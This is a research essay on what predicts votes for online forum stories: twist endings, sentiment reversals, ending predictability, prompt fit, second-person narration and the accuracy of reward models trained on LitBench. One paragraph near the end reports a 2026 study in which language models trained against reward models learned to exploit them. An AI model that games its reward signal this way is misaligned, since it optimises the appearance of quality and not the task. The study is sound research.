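Here are four ways to end it:

| Kind of ending | What happens | Effect on the earlier scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Twist | On her way out, the woman signs the visitors' book. Under "relationship to resident" she writes "daughter." | The news was about herself, and her father no longer recognizes her. |
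| Punchline | "Tell her to come soon," he says. "And to bring some decent tea." | "Come soon" gets a second meaning. The rest stays as it was. |
| Reversal of fortune | One evening, the news is that his daughter has died. | They keep their meaning, but his luck has changed. |
| Suspense | The daughter has promised to visit on Sunday. At ten that night there is a knock at the door, and it is her. | They keep their meaning, and readers learn the answer to a question they were already asking. |

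Twists are hardest to distinguish from punchlines. The joke about the grandfather who went to the bank every Friday works like a very short twist, because its second sentence changes the meaning of the first. But a punchline is meant to get a laugh and often changes the meaning of only a line or two, while a twist changes the meaning of much of the story and can be sad. Some endings are both, such as the forum story in which a singer bows to applause and then pours out the shampoo.

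A surprise is a twist only if it reveals something new about the story so far. A meteor hitting the old man's building would surprise nearly every reader, but it would reveal nothing new about the tea or the daughter.

### Twists in forum stories

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of scores for stories with and without twist endings in the same thread. Fein and colleagues saw twists among the winning stories in their 50 LitBench pairs but didn't count how many had one.

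CreativePreferences comes closest to counting twist endings. Spangher and colleagues had a language model describe stories in about 60 words without showing it their scores. The descriptions mentioned a comic twist or subversion in 41% of high-scoring stories and 31% of low-scoring ones. If the two groups are the same size, a story with this feature has a 57% chance of being high-scoring, compared with 46% for a story without it. Ranking stories by this feature alone would give an AUC of 0.55, slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

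Even that small difference is hard to attribute to twists. The category combines twists with jokes and anything else that subverts readers' expectations, and it would leave out the sad ending with the visitors' book. The comparison also doesn't adjust for posting time or the popularity of the premise. The sample may be tiny too. The researchers mention reading 40 descriptions by hand, and if the percentages come from those 40, the difference is about two stories.

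Spangher and colleagues also tried an automatic check for stories that withhold a key fact, which is closer to the definition of a twist. It flagged 49% of stories and missed real cases, so they classed it as noisy. A check passed only if at least six of eight flagged stories had the feature and at most one of six unflagged stories did.

The verification of the checks was poorly suited to endings because it used texts cut at 1,500 characters (roughly 270 words), about half of an average LitBench test story. For an average-length story, the verifier would have seen information being withheld but not the reveal. Some of the apparent errors could come from the missing endings.

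A related check did pass. It tests for a payoff that depends on the reader's prior knowledge, as when the last line reveals that the ship is the Titanic. About 17% of stories have such a payoff, and its presence predicts scores with an AUC of only 0.52.

### The 44% figure

Two human annotators working with Spangher and colleagues found twists by comparing two groups of texts. For each task, they read 50 texts that scored much higher under a model trained on the texts and recorded preferences than under the written criteria. They described what these texts had in common, compared with texts whose two scores were closer.

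In 62% of the texts, the annotators found an explanation in the text itself. Of those, 44% had what the researchers call a twist, so about 27% of all the texts had one. (Clear writing was slightly more common, at 51% of the texts with an explanation.)

The 44% figure pools stories with several other kinds of text, and Spangher and colleagues don't give a separate figure for fiction. The examples they print include a press release from the retailer Target about firearms in its stores and a BBC headline about people who can't form mental images. They also define a twist broadly, to include both a surprise at the end and a text that connects its answer to a bigger picture. An answer to a math question could qualify by closing with a remark about a more general theorem.

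The 44% figure is not the share of popular texts with a twist, because the annotators were reading texts on which two predictors disagreed. Spangher and colleagues don't report how common twists were in the comparison texts. The annotators also knew which texts the criteria had underrated, which could have encouraged them to look for something that written criteria would miss. An appendix describes the annotation as incomplete, so the figure may change.

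The finding suggests that twists are hard to capture in written criteria. This is plausible, since a criterion such as "the ending surprises the reader" would fit both the meteor ending and the visitors' book ending.

### Reversals of fortune in films, novels and fundraising pitches

In *Narrative reversals and story success*, the largest study of plot turns and success, Knight, Rocklage and Bart (2024) measured reversals of fortune in films, television episodes, novels and GoFundMe fundraising pitches, but not in forum stories. They put the total at about 30,000, although their four final samples add up to 32,848.

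Knight and colleagues started with a list that scores words for sentiment from −4 to +4. "Disaster" scores −3.1 and "lovely" scores +2.8. For each film, they averaged the scores of the words in the subtitles within each of 100 overlapping five-minute stretches. The resulting curve rises when the language becomes more positive and falls when it becomes more negative. An algorithm then marked the points where the curve's trend reversed. They counted these reversals and measured the average size of the swing between them.

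The average film had about 14 reversals. In the romantic comedy *10 Things I Hate About You*, an early one comes when the story moves from a boy's infatuation with a girl, with words such as "beautiful" and "love," to her older sister, with words such as "jerk."

Texts with more reversals did better in all four groups, as did texts with larger reversals. The table shows the estimated difference between texts with the fewest and the most reversals, and between texts with the smallest and the largest.

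| Texts | Sample | Measure of success | Fewest to most reversals | Smallest to largest average swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 3,713 | Rating on the film site IMDb | 1.4 stars higher | 0.4 stars higher |
| Television episodes | 19,339 | IMDb rating | 0.35 stars higher | 0.30 stars higher |
| Novels | 8,663 | Downloads from the free library Project Gutenberg | 110% more | 160% more |
| Fundraising pitches | 1,133 | Chance of reaching the goal | 39 percentage points higher | 49 percentage points higher |

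(The University of Toronto's *'Narrative reversal' is key to telling a great story* gives the fundraising result as "39 per cent more likely," which is a much smaller effect. If a pitch starts with a 10% chance, a 39% improvement brings it to about 14%, and 39 percentage points bring it to 49%.)

These differences are large partly because they compare extremes. For films, the number and size of reversals together account for only about 2% of the variation in ratings. Films with about three more reversals (one standard deviation) were rated 0.17 stars higher. This difference fell to 0.09 stars after Knight and colleagues adjusted for budget, genre, length, year and other features. The 1.4-star difference in the table probably comes from the unadjusted estimate, because the adjusted estimate would produce it only if the extremes were about 46 reversals apart.

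The researchers also acknowledge that their data can't establish cause, but they did compare television episodes within the same series, which removes many differences in writers, style and audience. Episodes with more reversals still had slightly higher ratings, by 0.02 stars for each standard deviation more reversals.

### Why a swing in sentiment isn't a twist

The method would get the tea story backwards. The curve would fall at the reversal of fortune because "died" is a negative word, but it would barely move at the twist, which depends on the nearly neutral words "signs," "relationship" and "daughter."

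Knight and colleagues also used stretches of text too long to isolate a last line, with 10,000 words at a time for novels and 500 for fundraising pitches. Even a 500-word stretch would cover nearly all of an average LitBench test story.

They mention their most relevant result for endings only briefly. Psychologists have proposed that people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its final one. If this applied to plots, those with larger final reversals should get higher ratings. In films, the size of the final reversal had no significant effect on ratings, and the estimate was slightly negative. The other three groups gave similar results. This is some evidence against the idea that a dramatic last turn wins over an audience, though we can learn little from it about a quiet last line that changes the meaning of the story.

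### Measuring how hard an ending is to predict

In *Spoiler Alert*, Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measure surprise more directly. They give a language model the first part of a story and have it predict the ending 100 times. A second model checks whether each prediction matches the rest of the actual story. The no-rate is the share of predictions that don't match, so if 85 of the 100 don't match, the no-rate is 0.85.

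They repeat this at each sentence from 10% to 99% of the way through the story and average the results. They also report a late no-rate, which covers only points at least 80% of the way through. The late rate is more useful for endings, because any story is hard to predict from its opening.

Suppose that just before the woman reaches the visitors' book, 30 of the 100 predictions say she is the daughter. The no-rate is then 0.70. If the clue had been more obvious and 90 predictions had been right, the no-rate would be 0.10, and most readers would probably have guessed too.

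Sui and colleagues compared four collections of stories of 500 to 5,000 words. The collections included *Tell Me a Story*, a dataset of amateur stories written in a guided setting, and stories from StoryStar, a public site where anyone can post. They also included stories by ten language models that had ranked highly on a creative-writing benchmark. Each model wrote from the same 32 story briefs.

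| Collection | Stories | Average words | No-rate | Late no-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 261 | 3,365 | 0.765 | 0.607 |
| *Tell Me a Story* | 100 | 1,411 | 0.693 | 0.311 |
| StoryStar | 100 | 2,612 | 0.656 | 0.375 |
| Ten language models | 320 | 1,367 | 0.630 | 0.215 |

Late in a *New Yorker* story, about 61 of 100 predictions were still wrong, compared with about 22 for the stories by language models.

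The *New Yorker* stories are also more than twice as long as the model-written ones, and a longer story has more plot left to get wrong. Sui and colleagues checked whether length explained the ranking, and found that an extra standard deviation of length raised the no-rate by only about 0.02. With word count held constant, the model-written stories and the StoryStar stories were both still 0.10 below *The New Yorker*. The gap for *Tell Me a Story* shrank to 0.04, which is small enough to be due to chance.

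They then sorted all the stories into four groups by length. *The New Yorker* had the highest late no-rate in every group, and the language models had the lowest. StoryStar's stories are longer than those in *Tell Me a Story* but have a lower overall no-rate, which is further evidence against length as the explanation.

The evidence that the no-rate matches what readers feel is weaker. Five humanities experts rated how well six model-written stories held their tension. Their ratings tended to rise with the no-rate (correlation 0.66), but with only six stories, the plausible range for the correlation was −0.50 to 1.00.

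Three of the experts also checked individual predictions. When two of them agreed on whether a prediction matched the real ending, the judging model gave the same answer 68% of the time. Its agreement with them was weaker late in the stories, where the experts agreed with each other most. Different instructions may be part of the problem, since the experts had to see the same specific event in both endings, while the model could accept a similar emotional arc. The weaker agreement is a concern because late predictions matter most for a twist.

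### Unpredictable endings with and without a twist

The no-rate captures only half of the definition of a twist, because it measures whether the ending was hard to foresee but not whether it changes the meaning of earlier scenes. The meteor would have a no-rate close to 1. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that a story can be both unpredictable and incoherent, and they treat unpredictability as necessary but not sufficient for tension.

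An ending can also stay uncertain without any hidden fact. In John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village," a married man walks a woman home and goes up to see her apartment. When 91% of the story had passed, 45 of the 100 predictions were still wrong. This is suspense, because readers know everything they need to know about the situation and are waiting to see what the two will do.

Sui and colleagues also count how often the no-rate curve sharply changes direction, a second measure meant to follow twists and revelations more closely. In Joy Williams's surreal story "The Fellow," each small revelation makes the ending briefly easier to guess until another one overturns the guess. The curve turns sharply at 34% of the points they tested. In Ludmilla Petrushevskaya's "Poor Girl," the ending is hard to predict nearly all the way through, and the curve turns sharply at only 5% of the points.

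This second measure suits a story with several revelations better than one with a single twist in its last line, because a turn in the curve takes some length of text to show and the measurements stop at 99% of the text. Longer stories also tend to have more sharp turns simply because they have more points to measure.

None of the four collections comes with forum votes, so the comparison can't show whether voters prefer unpredictable endings. Researchers could test this on many LitBench pairs by calculating the late no-rate for both stories and checking whether the less predictable one usually won. They would have to leave out the shortest stories or adapt the method for them, since a 50-word story may have only four or five sentences.

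### A cheap device or a sign of planning?

Some twists need no preparation. The forum story about God and Satan ends by revealing that Satan is a patient in an asylum, and the same ending would work for a story about a dragon hunt or a space battle. A writer could add it to a finished draft without changing anything else. The visitors' book twist is harder to reuse because it needs a father who asks for news and a woman who always has some, and both details have to seem ordinary on a first reading.

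An ending that fits almost any story is also easier to guess. Regular readers of the forum have probably seen endings that reveal an asylum, a dream or a narrator who was dead all along. These endings are also in a language model's training data, so they may turn up among its 100 predictions and lower the no-rate. Forecasting could therefore help separate stock twists from fresh ones, but it can't separate a fresh twist from an arbitrary event such as a meteor strike.

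Even a carefully prepared twist can leave a story with a thinner character. If the tea story follows the woman's thoughts, it can't show her thinking of the man as her father, although she would hardly think of anything else. The writer has to keep readers at a distance from her or make her thoughts evasive. The version with suspense can show her grief from the first line.

Sui and colleagues found some experimental evidence that planning makes endings less predictable. They had language models study a well-known story, write a detailed plan for a new one, and write the new story from that plan. The plan set out what to reveal and withhold in each scene. The late no-rate rose from 0.137 to 0.340 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 0.185 to 0.296 for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 0.329 to 0.443 for GPT-5.2.

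All three remained well below *The New Yorker*'s 0.607. The researchers haven't isolated which part of the procedure helped, and their final instruction to the models was to sustain tension, which could have had an effect even without a plan. Still, the results fit the idea that holding back information until late in a story takes some preparation.

Voters may not notice the preparation for a twist, because much of it becomes visible only on a second reading and people scrolling through a thread often vote after one. A reader can upvote either a stock twist or a well-prepared one because they enjoyed the surprise.

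Writing prompts that ask for a twist can be used to test whether voters reward preparation, meaning earlier details that change meaning at the end of the story. Nearly every reply to these prompts has a twist, so the presence of a twist alone can't explain why one reply outscored another. Readers who can't see the scores could mark the preparatory details in each story. If voters reward preparation, replies with more of these details should score higher than others of similar length and posting time. The better-prepared shampoo story outscored the asylum story under one such prompt, but a single pair could easily have gone that way for other reasons.

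## Prompt fit and second-person address

When a writing prompt requires a twist in 50 words or fewer, anyone can check whether a reply meets both requirements. Most prompts just describe a situation. In one, you love someone who is happily married and dying of cancer. The devil offers to save their life, on condition that you never find true love and never tell them what you did.

In one reply, a man named Mark loves his childhood friend Jean. When she falls ill, he pleads with God, the devil and anything else that might be listening, and she recovers. Mark never tells her. He ends up with a woman named Rebecca and explains that he never found true love because Rebecca found him.

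It's hard to say how well this story fits its prompt. No devil appears, nobody sets out any terms, and Jean marries only after she recovers. But Mark keeps both conditions exactly, and the ending works best for readers who remember how one of them was worded.

### Four kinds of prompt fit

Prompt fit can mean at least four things. The table gives an invented example of each for a real writing prompt, in which a genie gets out of the lamp after 10,000 years and can't understand a word its new master says.

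| What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|
| Carries out the premise literally | The genie guesses at the wishes from the master's gestures and delivers eleven goats. |
| Uses the premise as a springboard | A woman in her first week in a new country nods at everything her employer says. The only lamp is on his desk. |
| Repeats the prompt's words | The story opens by copying the prompt's phrase about 10,000 years of imprisonment. |
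| Chooses a popular writing prompt | The writer skips the genie and answers a prompt whose thread is already full of readers. |

Each of these could raise a story's score for a different reason. People open a thread because they like the premise, so a story that carries it out gives them what they wanted. A springboard story may disappoint them, but it may also stand out in a thread where every other story follows the premise closely. Repeating the prompt's words makes the connection obvious to readers who skim. A popular prompt brings more readers, whatever the story is like.

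A story can have one kind of fit without the others. The story about the new arrival might never use the word "genie," while another story could copy the prompt's first sentence and then wander off to a dragon hunt. Counting shared words is easy, but it's a poor test of whether a story carries out its premise. (The count also tends to rise with length, since a longer story has more chances to use any given word.)

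### Checking prompt fit automatically

Springboard stories would be hard for a program to pick out, because every story adds something to its premise. The genie prompt doesn't name the master or mention what the master wants, so even the most literal reply has to invent both. A check that treats invention as a departure from the premise will flag nearly every story.

Spangher and colleagues looked for properties of the texts in CreativePreferences that a program could verify, as it can verify that code passes its tests. A program can check that a reply stays within 50 words, for example, but it can't easily tell whether a god's mischief is subtle. For the forum stories, automatic checks applied to only 0.4% of texts, and their AUC was 0.490, no better than guessing.

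A more promising approach would be to list the details of each premise and have readers label each one as kept, changed or missing. The prompt about the devil has six: the unrequited love, the happy marriage, the cancer, the offer and its two conditions. Mark's story keeps the love, the cancer and both conditions (one through wordplay), delays the marriage, and leaves out the explicit offer. With enough stories labeled this way, researchers could see whether voters mind a missing detail, and whether they mind less when the writer has replaced it with something good.

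### How much does the choice of writing prompt matter?

Among writing prompts with at least two stories in CreativePreferences, knowing the prompt appears to remove 48% of the uncertainty about whether a story scored high. Spangher and colleagues report this reduction as 0.318 nats; a fair coin flip has an uncertainty of 0.693 nats.

Much of this link would appear even if prompts had no effect. If each prompt had two stories and their labels were assigned by coin flip, the same calculation would give 50%.

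With three stories per prompt, all three labels match a quarter of the time, and the prompt then seems to settle them completely. Otherwise they split two to one, which leaves 92% of the uncertainty of a fair coin. The uncertainty that remains is 0.75 × 0.92, or 69%, so the prompt appears to remove 31%. The effect shrinks as the groups get larger:

| Stories per writing prompt | Uncertainty the prompt appears to remove by luck alone |
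|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 31% |
| 4 | 22% |
| 10 | 8% |

The prompts in the calculation have about 2.6 stories each, which puts the chance level at roughly 37%. (The labels in this part of the dataset can't be evenly split, because 0.318 nats is 48% of about 0.66, not of 0.693. Allowing for this moves the chance level by only about a point.)

The reported 48% is therefore about 11 points above chance, which is weak evidence that a story's prompt determines its score. If every group has two or three stories and the labels are balanced, two stories for the same prompt would land in the same half of the dataset about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

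Even the part above chance may not come from the premise. Stories in the same thread were often posted within days of each other, when the forum had about the same number of active readers. A busy month could raise all of their scores, and the calculation would include that increase in the prompt's effect.

The figure could also understate how much the prompt matters for the most popular stories. The label records only whether a story reached a score of 10, so stories scoring 12 and 1,893 get the same label. A premise might barely affect whether a story reaches 10 but strongly affect whether it reaches 1,000.

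Spangher and colleagues could correct the estimate by shuffling the labels among the stories, repeating the calculation and subtracting the result. They make a similar correction to other information estimates in the same work, but don't mention one for this figure.

### What pairs for the same prompt can teach

LitBench keeps the popularity of the prompt out of the comparison by pairing stories that answer the same one. A simplified formula shows what a reward model can learn from such pairs. Let the reward for a story be

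reward = p + w × f + c

where p is the credit the model gives for the writing prompt, f is how well the story fits it (from 0 to 1), w is how much weight the model gives to fit, and c covers everything else. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards for stories A and B:

difference = w × (f_A − f_B) + (c_A − c_B)

Both stories in a pair get the same credit for the prompt, so that credit cancels out when they are compared. These pairs therefore can't teach a reward model to favor popular premises, which helps if the aim is to reward the writing.

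Training never compared stories from different threads, so rewards for stories with different prompts may not be on the same scale. A genie story that gets 2.1 isn't necessarily better than a story about the devil that gets 1.4. A developer can still use the rewards to choose the best of several stories for one prompt.

Similarly, if both stories fit the prompt equally well, f_A − f_B is zero, and the weight on fit doesn't affect the model's penalty. This is probably common in LitBench, because people who answer a prompt about a genie mostly write about the genie, and a reply that ignores the prompt will rarely get the 10 upvotes it needs to enter the dataset.

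The off-topic stories that do get 10 upvotes are also exceptions that readers liked despite the poor fit. If 1 in 100 of LitBench's stories ignored their prompts, about 870 of the 43,827 training pairs would pair an off-topic story with one that fits. If the off-topic story lost 60% of the time, about 520 of those pairs would train the model to value fit and 350 would train it to do the opposite. The model would learn almost nothing about how to judge off-topic stories from the other 98% of pairs.

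Smaller differences in fit should be more common. One reply might use five details from a premise and another only three, and the votes could show whether readers care. A reward model might learn from many such pairs that details matter a little, without learning how low to rate a story that ignores the prompt.

### Making losing stories by dropping requirements

Developers can fill this gap by adding pairs in which the loser is deliberately off-topic. The easiest choice is a story written for a different prompt. But a story about a genie and a story about a dentist differ in most of their nouns, so the reward model could pick the winner by matching its words to the prompt's. It would then learn to reward repetition of the prompt's words, and a language model trained on its rewards might start repeating lines from the prompt throughout its stories.

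A method from Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, produces losers that are harder to spot. They worked with writing requests made to chatbots, which include stories as well as plans, academic writing and practical documents. Each request contains several requirements about content, style, format or length. The method has three steps:

1. Take an answer to the full request. This is the winner.
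2. Remove one or more requirements and get an answer to the shortened request. This is the loser.
3. Give the reward model the full request with each answer, and use the Bradley–Terry formula to train it to reward the winner more.

For the genie prompt, the shortened version might leave out the language barrier. The losing story would then be a competent one about a genie, a lamp and a master who makes three wishes and gets them. It would share most of its vocabulary with the full prompt, so the reward model would have to detect that the story contains no misunderstanding.

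Ren and colleagues tested reward models on 2,750 answers in sets of five. The language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote one answer to each full request and four more to versions with one, two, three and four requirements removed. The reward model then had to rank the five answers from the fewest missing requirements to the most. A random order would be correct once in 120 tries.

| Who ranked the answers | Sets in exactly the right order |
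|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose reward model | 32.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, another general-purpose reward model | 45.3% |
| The reward model trained on dropped requirements | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger language model acting as a judge | 78.7% |
| Human annotators | 79.4% |

The low scores of the two general-purpose models suggest that ordinary preference training can leave a reward model poor at judging whether a text does what the request asked. Training with dropped requirements seems to fix much of this, though the large judge did as well without it. A developer may still prefer the specialized model, since it has about a tenth as many parameters and is cheaper to run millions of times during training.

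Ren and colleagues also used their reward model to train five language models. On the literature and art section of WritingBench, a collection of writing tasks, the models' scores rose by 1.0 to 6.3 points out of 100. WritingBench also assesses whether texts meet requirements for style, format and length, so we would expect some improvement from a reward for meeting requirements. The higher scores don't show that readers would enjoy the stories more.

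The losing answers, which are written from a shortened version of the request, aren't always worse. If the full request asks for a sad ending and the shortened one doesn't, the language model may write a sad ending anyway. Dropping a length requirement can also make the losing answers systematically longer or shorter, and the reward model may learn to recognize length instead of prompt fit.

A bigger concern for fiction is that the method treats every missing requirement as a fault. The forum's rules let writers leave details out, and readers may enjoy what replaces them. A reward model trained only on dropped requirements would probably score Mark's story lower for its missing devil, even if no reader minded.

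Developers could soften the penalty by mixing these pairs with pairs based on votes, but they would have to decide how many of each to use. They can't work this out from the votes, because very few pairs in LitBench show how much to penalize an off-topic story.

### "You" in the writing prompt and "you" in the story

Many writing prompts address the writer as "you", who might be a genie, a person who wakes up looking decades older, or a supervillain whom nobody fears. The replies often switch out of the second person. For example, Spangher and colleagues describe a story whose prompt begins "You are a necromancer" and whose narrator starts with "I was never one for grand gestures."

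Second person can therefore appear in the prompt, the story, both or neither. The two stories in a LitBench pair answer the same prompt, so a "you" in the prompt can't explain why one story won. In the formula above, it belongs to p, which disappears. Only second person in the story can differ within a pair, so it is the only kind that a reward model can learn to favor from the pairs.

If the reward model receives the prompt along with the story, it can also learn a more specific rule. For example, if voters like stories that keep the prompt's point of view, the model might give higher scores to second-person stories only when the prompt uses "you."

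The effects of the two are easier to confuse in CreativePreferences, because most comparisons are between stories for different prompts and the model's input includes the prompt. The test uses different prompts from the training data, so memorizing how a particular premise did won't help a model, but it can still learn whether premises beginning with "You are" tend to do well.

This could make second-person stories look more successful than they are. In the invented example below, prompts with "you" attract more votes and also more second-person stories. Within each type of prompt, the story's narrative person makes no difference to votes.

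| Writing prompt | Second-person stories that score at least 10 | Other stories that score at least 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses "you" | 18 of 30 (60%) | 42 of 70 (60%) |
| Doesn't use "you" | 2 of 5 (40%) | 38 of 95 (40%) |
| Both together | 20 of 35 (57%) | 80 of 165 (48%) |

Across all the stories, those in second person are 9 percentage points more likely to get a high score, and the prompts account for the whole difference.

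### Identifying second-person stories

In a second-person story, "you" is the main character, as in "You climb out of the lamp and bow." Counting the word "you" isn't enough to identify one, because characters say "you" to each other in dialogue and a first-person narrator can speak to a listener. Mark, a first-person narrator, tells his listener that they probably think he's crazy, but his story is still about himself.

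*The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* applies a better method to 272,600 forum stories and 206,226 stories by the language model GPT-3.5. A program first groups all the words in a story that refer to the same character, including names, descriptions and pronouns. The character with the most mentions counts as the protagonist. If more than half of the protagonist's pronouns are second-person, the story counts as second person. The same rule identifies first-person stories, and the rest count as third person.

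This handles most dialogue, because a "you" spoken to a minor character belongs to that character's group. It will have trouble with some stories, such as a letter from a widow to her late husband, where "I" is the widow, "you" is the husband, and the label depends on which of them she mentions more. The program could also mislabel a story as third-person if its first-person narrator mostly watches someone else.

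The researchers used these labels to compare how people and GPT-3.5 portray their protagonists, for instance how powerful or positive the characters seem. They didn't compare scores, so their analysis can't show whether readers favor second-person stories. None of the evidence here links second-person narration to story scores, and even the direction of any effect is unknown.

Second-person address could plausibly help or hurt a story. A reader who opened a thread because they liked the idea of being a genie is already in the role, and a second-person story lets them stay in it. If most replies use "I," one that uses "you" will also stand out. But a reader may resist being told what they feel, and "You sob with relief" reads oddly if you aren't moved. The writer may also keep the main character vague so that more readers can identify with them, which makes it harder to give them a distinctive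 voice.

Researchers could look for an effect by sorting LitBench's stories with the same program. Only pairs with exactly one second-person story would help. If 3% of the stories are in second person and spread evenly among the pairs, the training set would have about 2,550 such pairs. That is enough to detect a 55% win rate, which takes about 780 pairs, but far too few to detect a 51.5% win rate, which takes 8,700. If only 1% are in second person, there would be about 870 useful pairs.

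An experiment would be more convincing, and narrative person is easier to change than a joke or a twist. A writer can turn "I bowed to my new master" into "You bowed to your new master" without changing the plot, length or most of the wording. Each reader would see one version of the story, half of them after a prompt that begins "You are a genie" and half after one that begins "A genie gets out of its lamp." If second person helps only after the first prompt, readers probably like the story to continue in the prompt's voice. If it helps equally after both, they may like second-person narration in general.

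## What reward models trained on story votes learn

The best reward models trained on LitBench gave the higher-scored story the higher reward in 78% of test pairs, so votes are partly predictable from the text. But a model could reach 78% by recognizing craft, by favoring jokes and twists, or by doing both.

### Accuracy on LitBench

Fein and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models, which score each story separately, and generative reward models, which take both stories as input and output "A" or "B." They also tested language models not trained on the votes, prompting them to give reasoning before choosing a story.

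| Model | Trained on LitBench? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best Bradley–Terry model (Llama, 8 billion parameters) | Yes | 78% |
| Best generative reward model | Yes | 78% |
| Generative reward model that reasons first | Yes | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | No | 58% |

Training on votes raised the small Llama model's score from 58% to 78%. The trained model beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet by five points, or about 120 of the 2,480 test pairs, a larger gap than chance would plausibly produce.

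Fein and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning adds noise to judgments of stories. Their model may instead have had poor examples to learn from. It was trained on explanations written by GPT-4.1, which picks the winner in only 70% of pairs.

The untrained models' results depend partly on their instructions. The researchers wrote six versions and kept whichever worked best for each family of models. In three of the six, they asked which story would get more upvotes on Reddit, and in two of those they mentioned clever twists as something Reddit's readers like. They don't report which versions they kept. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of these three, its 73% partly measures what it had already learned about Reddit.

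### LitBench results from 2026

Later results are mostly lower. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six publicly available reward models, whose accuracy on LitBench ranged from 57.4% to 69.8%. UniRRM-14B, which had the best average across seven benchmarks, scored only 63.1% on LitBench. UltraRM-13B scored highest on LitBench but came last or second to last on two benchmarks of more general preferences. Skill at comparing chatbot answers evidently doesn't carry over well to predicting story votes.

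Li and colleagues also trained their own models on 60,000 preference pairs from several sources, including LitBench's training set. These models write a critique before choosing, and the best reached 69.6%. The gap from 78% may come from the critiques, the smaller share of story pairs in the training data, or other differences between the models.

In one comparison, training a model on people's written critiques of chatbot answers made it worse at predicting story votes. The model, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma, scored 67.0% on LitBench before any extra training and 63.8% afterward.

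Nobody seems to have published LitBench scores for the strongest language models of late 2026. These models may well beat 73%, the best score in 2025 for a model not trained on story votes.

### Training without the posting-order rule or length balancing

To check their selection rules, Fein and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models with about a billion parameters each on different versions of the data. They evaluated every model on the same LitBench test pairs.

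| Training data | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No rule about posting order | 395,000 | About 65% |
| Rule about posting order, but no length balancing | 1.03 million | About 70% |
| LitBench training set | 43,827 | Higher than both |

The model trained without length balancing could reach 70% despite its strong preference for longer stories. Suppose it was right in 90% of the pairs with a longer winner and 50% of those with a shorter winner. On a balanced test, its accuracy would be 70%, and it would choose the longer story 70% of the time. (The 1.03 million pairs also seem to include stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, so length balancing may not account for the whole difference from the LitBench set.)

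The 65% result is harder to interpret because every winner in the test was posted later than the loser. The 395,000 training pairs include many early winners, and if early stories tend to be written in haste, a model trained on those pairs may learn to favor signs of haste. Those choices would then count as errors on the test. Some of the improvement from the rule could come from making the training data resemble the test.

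The rule also creates a possible shortcut, because a model that could identify which story came later would get every LitBench pair right without assessing either story's quality. Some writers might reveal that they posted later with a line such as "I know I'm late to this one." Subtler signs could include a more polished style or an effort to differ from the replies already in the thread.

Researchers could measure this shortcut with the posting times in the public collection behind LitBench. They would train a model, without using the scores, to guess which of two replies came later, then run it on LitBench's test pairs. An accuracy near 50% would mostly rule out the shortcut. An accuracy of 65% would mean that a good part of the 78% might have nothing to do with what readers liked.

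Some evidence suggests that the trained models learned more than posting order. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 writing prompts. These stories had no posting times, thread positions or famous authors. The team's 8-billion-parameter reward model picked the best and worst story for each prompt, and readers recruited online preferred its best pick 57% of the time and its worst 41%.

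The 57% looks low next to 78%, especially for a choice between the best and worst of 64, partly because it is based on individual readers' choices, whereas a forum score combines many votes. If every reader had a 58% chance of agreeing with the model, a majority of 11 readers would agree with it about 71% of the time. The result doesn't show what these readers liked about the stories, since people recruited online can enjoy an easy joke as much as people on Reddit do.

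### What an accuracy of 78% can show

Always choosing the longer story is right for 65.25% of LitBench pairs before length balancing and about 50% afterwards. A model therefore needs more than length to reach 78% on the balanced test, though it could still combine length with genre, as in the earlier example of comic and horror premises.

The same kind of baseline works for any feature that a story either has or lacks. Let d be the share of pairs in which exactly one story has the feature, and w the share of those pairs that this story wins. Choosing the story with the feature, and guessing in all other pairs, gives

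accuracy = 0.5 + d × (w − 0.5)

If 40% of pairs have exactly one funny story and it wins 60% of the time, a model that picks the funny story in those pairs and guesses in the rest will be right 54% of the time. For this model to reach 78%, at least 56% of pairs would need to have exactly one funny story, even if the funny story always won. A single feature of this kind is very unlikely to explain the result.

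A reward model could predict which story got more upvotes by combining many weak clues. If it had 15 independent clues that each pointed to the winner 60% of the time, going with the majority would be right about 79% of the time. Real clues overlap, so the model would need more than 15 to reach that accuracy, but a language model can use far more. Some could be surface features, such as a joke or short paragraphs, and others could be signs of craft.

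Researchers have identified only some of these clues. On CreativePreferences, Spangher and colleagues got an AUC of 0.665 using their written criteria and automatic checks, and 0.792 when they added a model trained on the full text of the stories. The extra information could be craft that is hard to put into words, but it could also include incidental cues, such as wording that reveals when a story was written.

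Two reward models with nearly the same accuracy can have different weaknesses. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained language models against LitBench's reward model and against one for replies to counseling patients. They retrained the counseling reward model with about 15,000 extra pairs meant to correct its known faults. Its accuracy barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, but a language model trained against the new version still learned to exploit it, mostly in different ways.

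### StoryER, an earlier model trained on votes

In *StoryER* (2022), Chen, Vo and colleagues trained a model on forum votes, three years before LitBench. They paired stories that had at least 50 upvotes with stories from the same writing prompt that had none or a negative score. This produced 116,971 pairs from 63,929 stories of 200 to 800 words. They trained the model to score the popular story in each pair above the unpopular one by a set margin.

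StoryER's model picked the popular story in 73.93% of test pairs. This can't be compared directly with LitBench's 78%, because a gap of 50 upvotes should be easier to detect than the gap between 14 and 10. But StoryER had no rule about posting order, so many of its unpopular stories may have been good ones that nobody saw.

Chen and colleagues also tried a simpler predictor, perplexity, which measures how hard it is for a language model to predict a text's words. It picked the popular story in 61.8% of pairs. The trained model clearly learned something more, but perplexity alone achieved about half of that model's improvement over guessing. Chen and colleagues report no baseline for length, although popular stories in the test set were about 7% longer (488 words on average, against 455).

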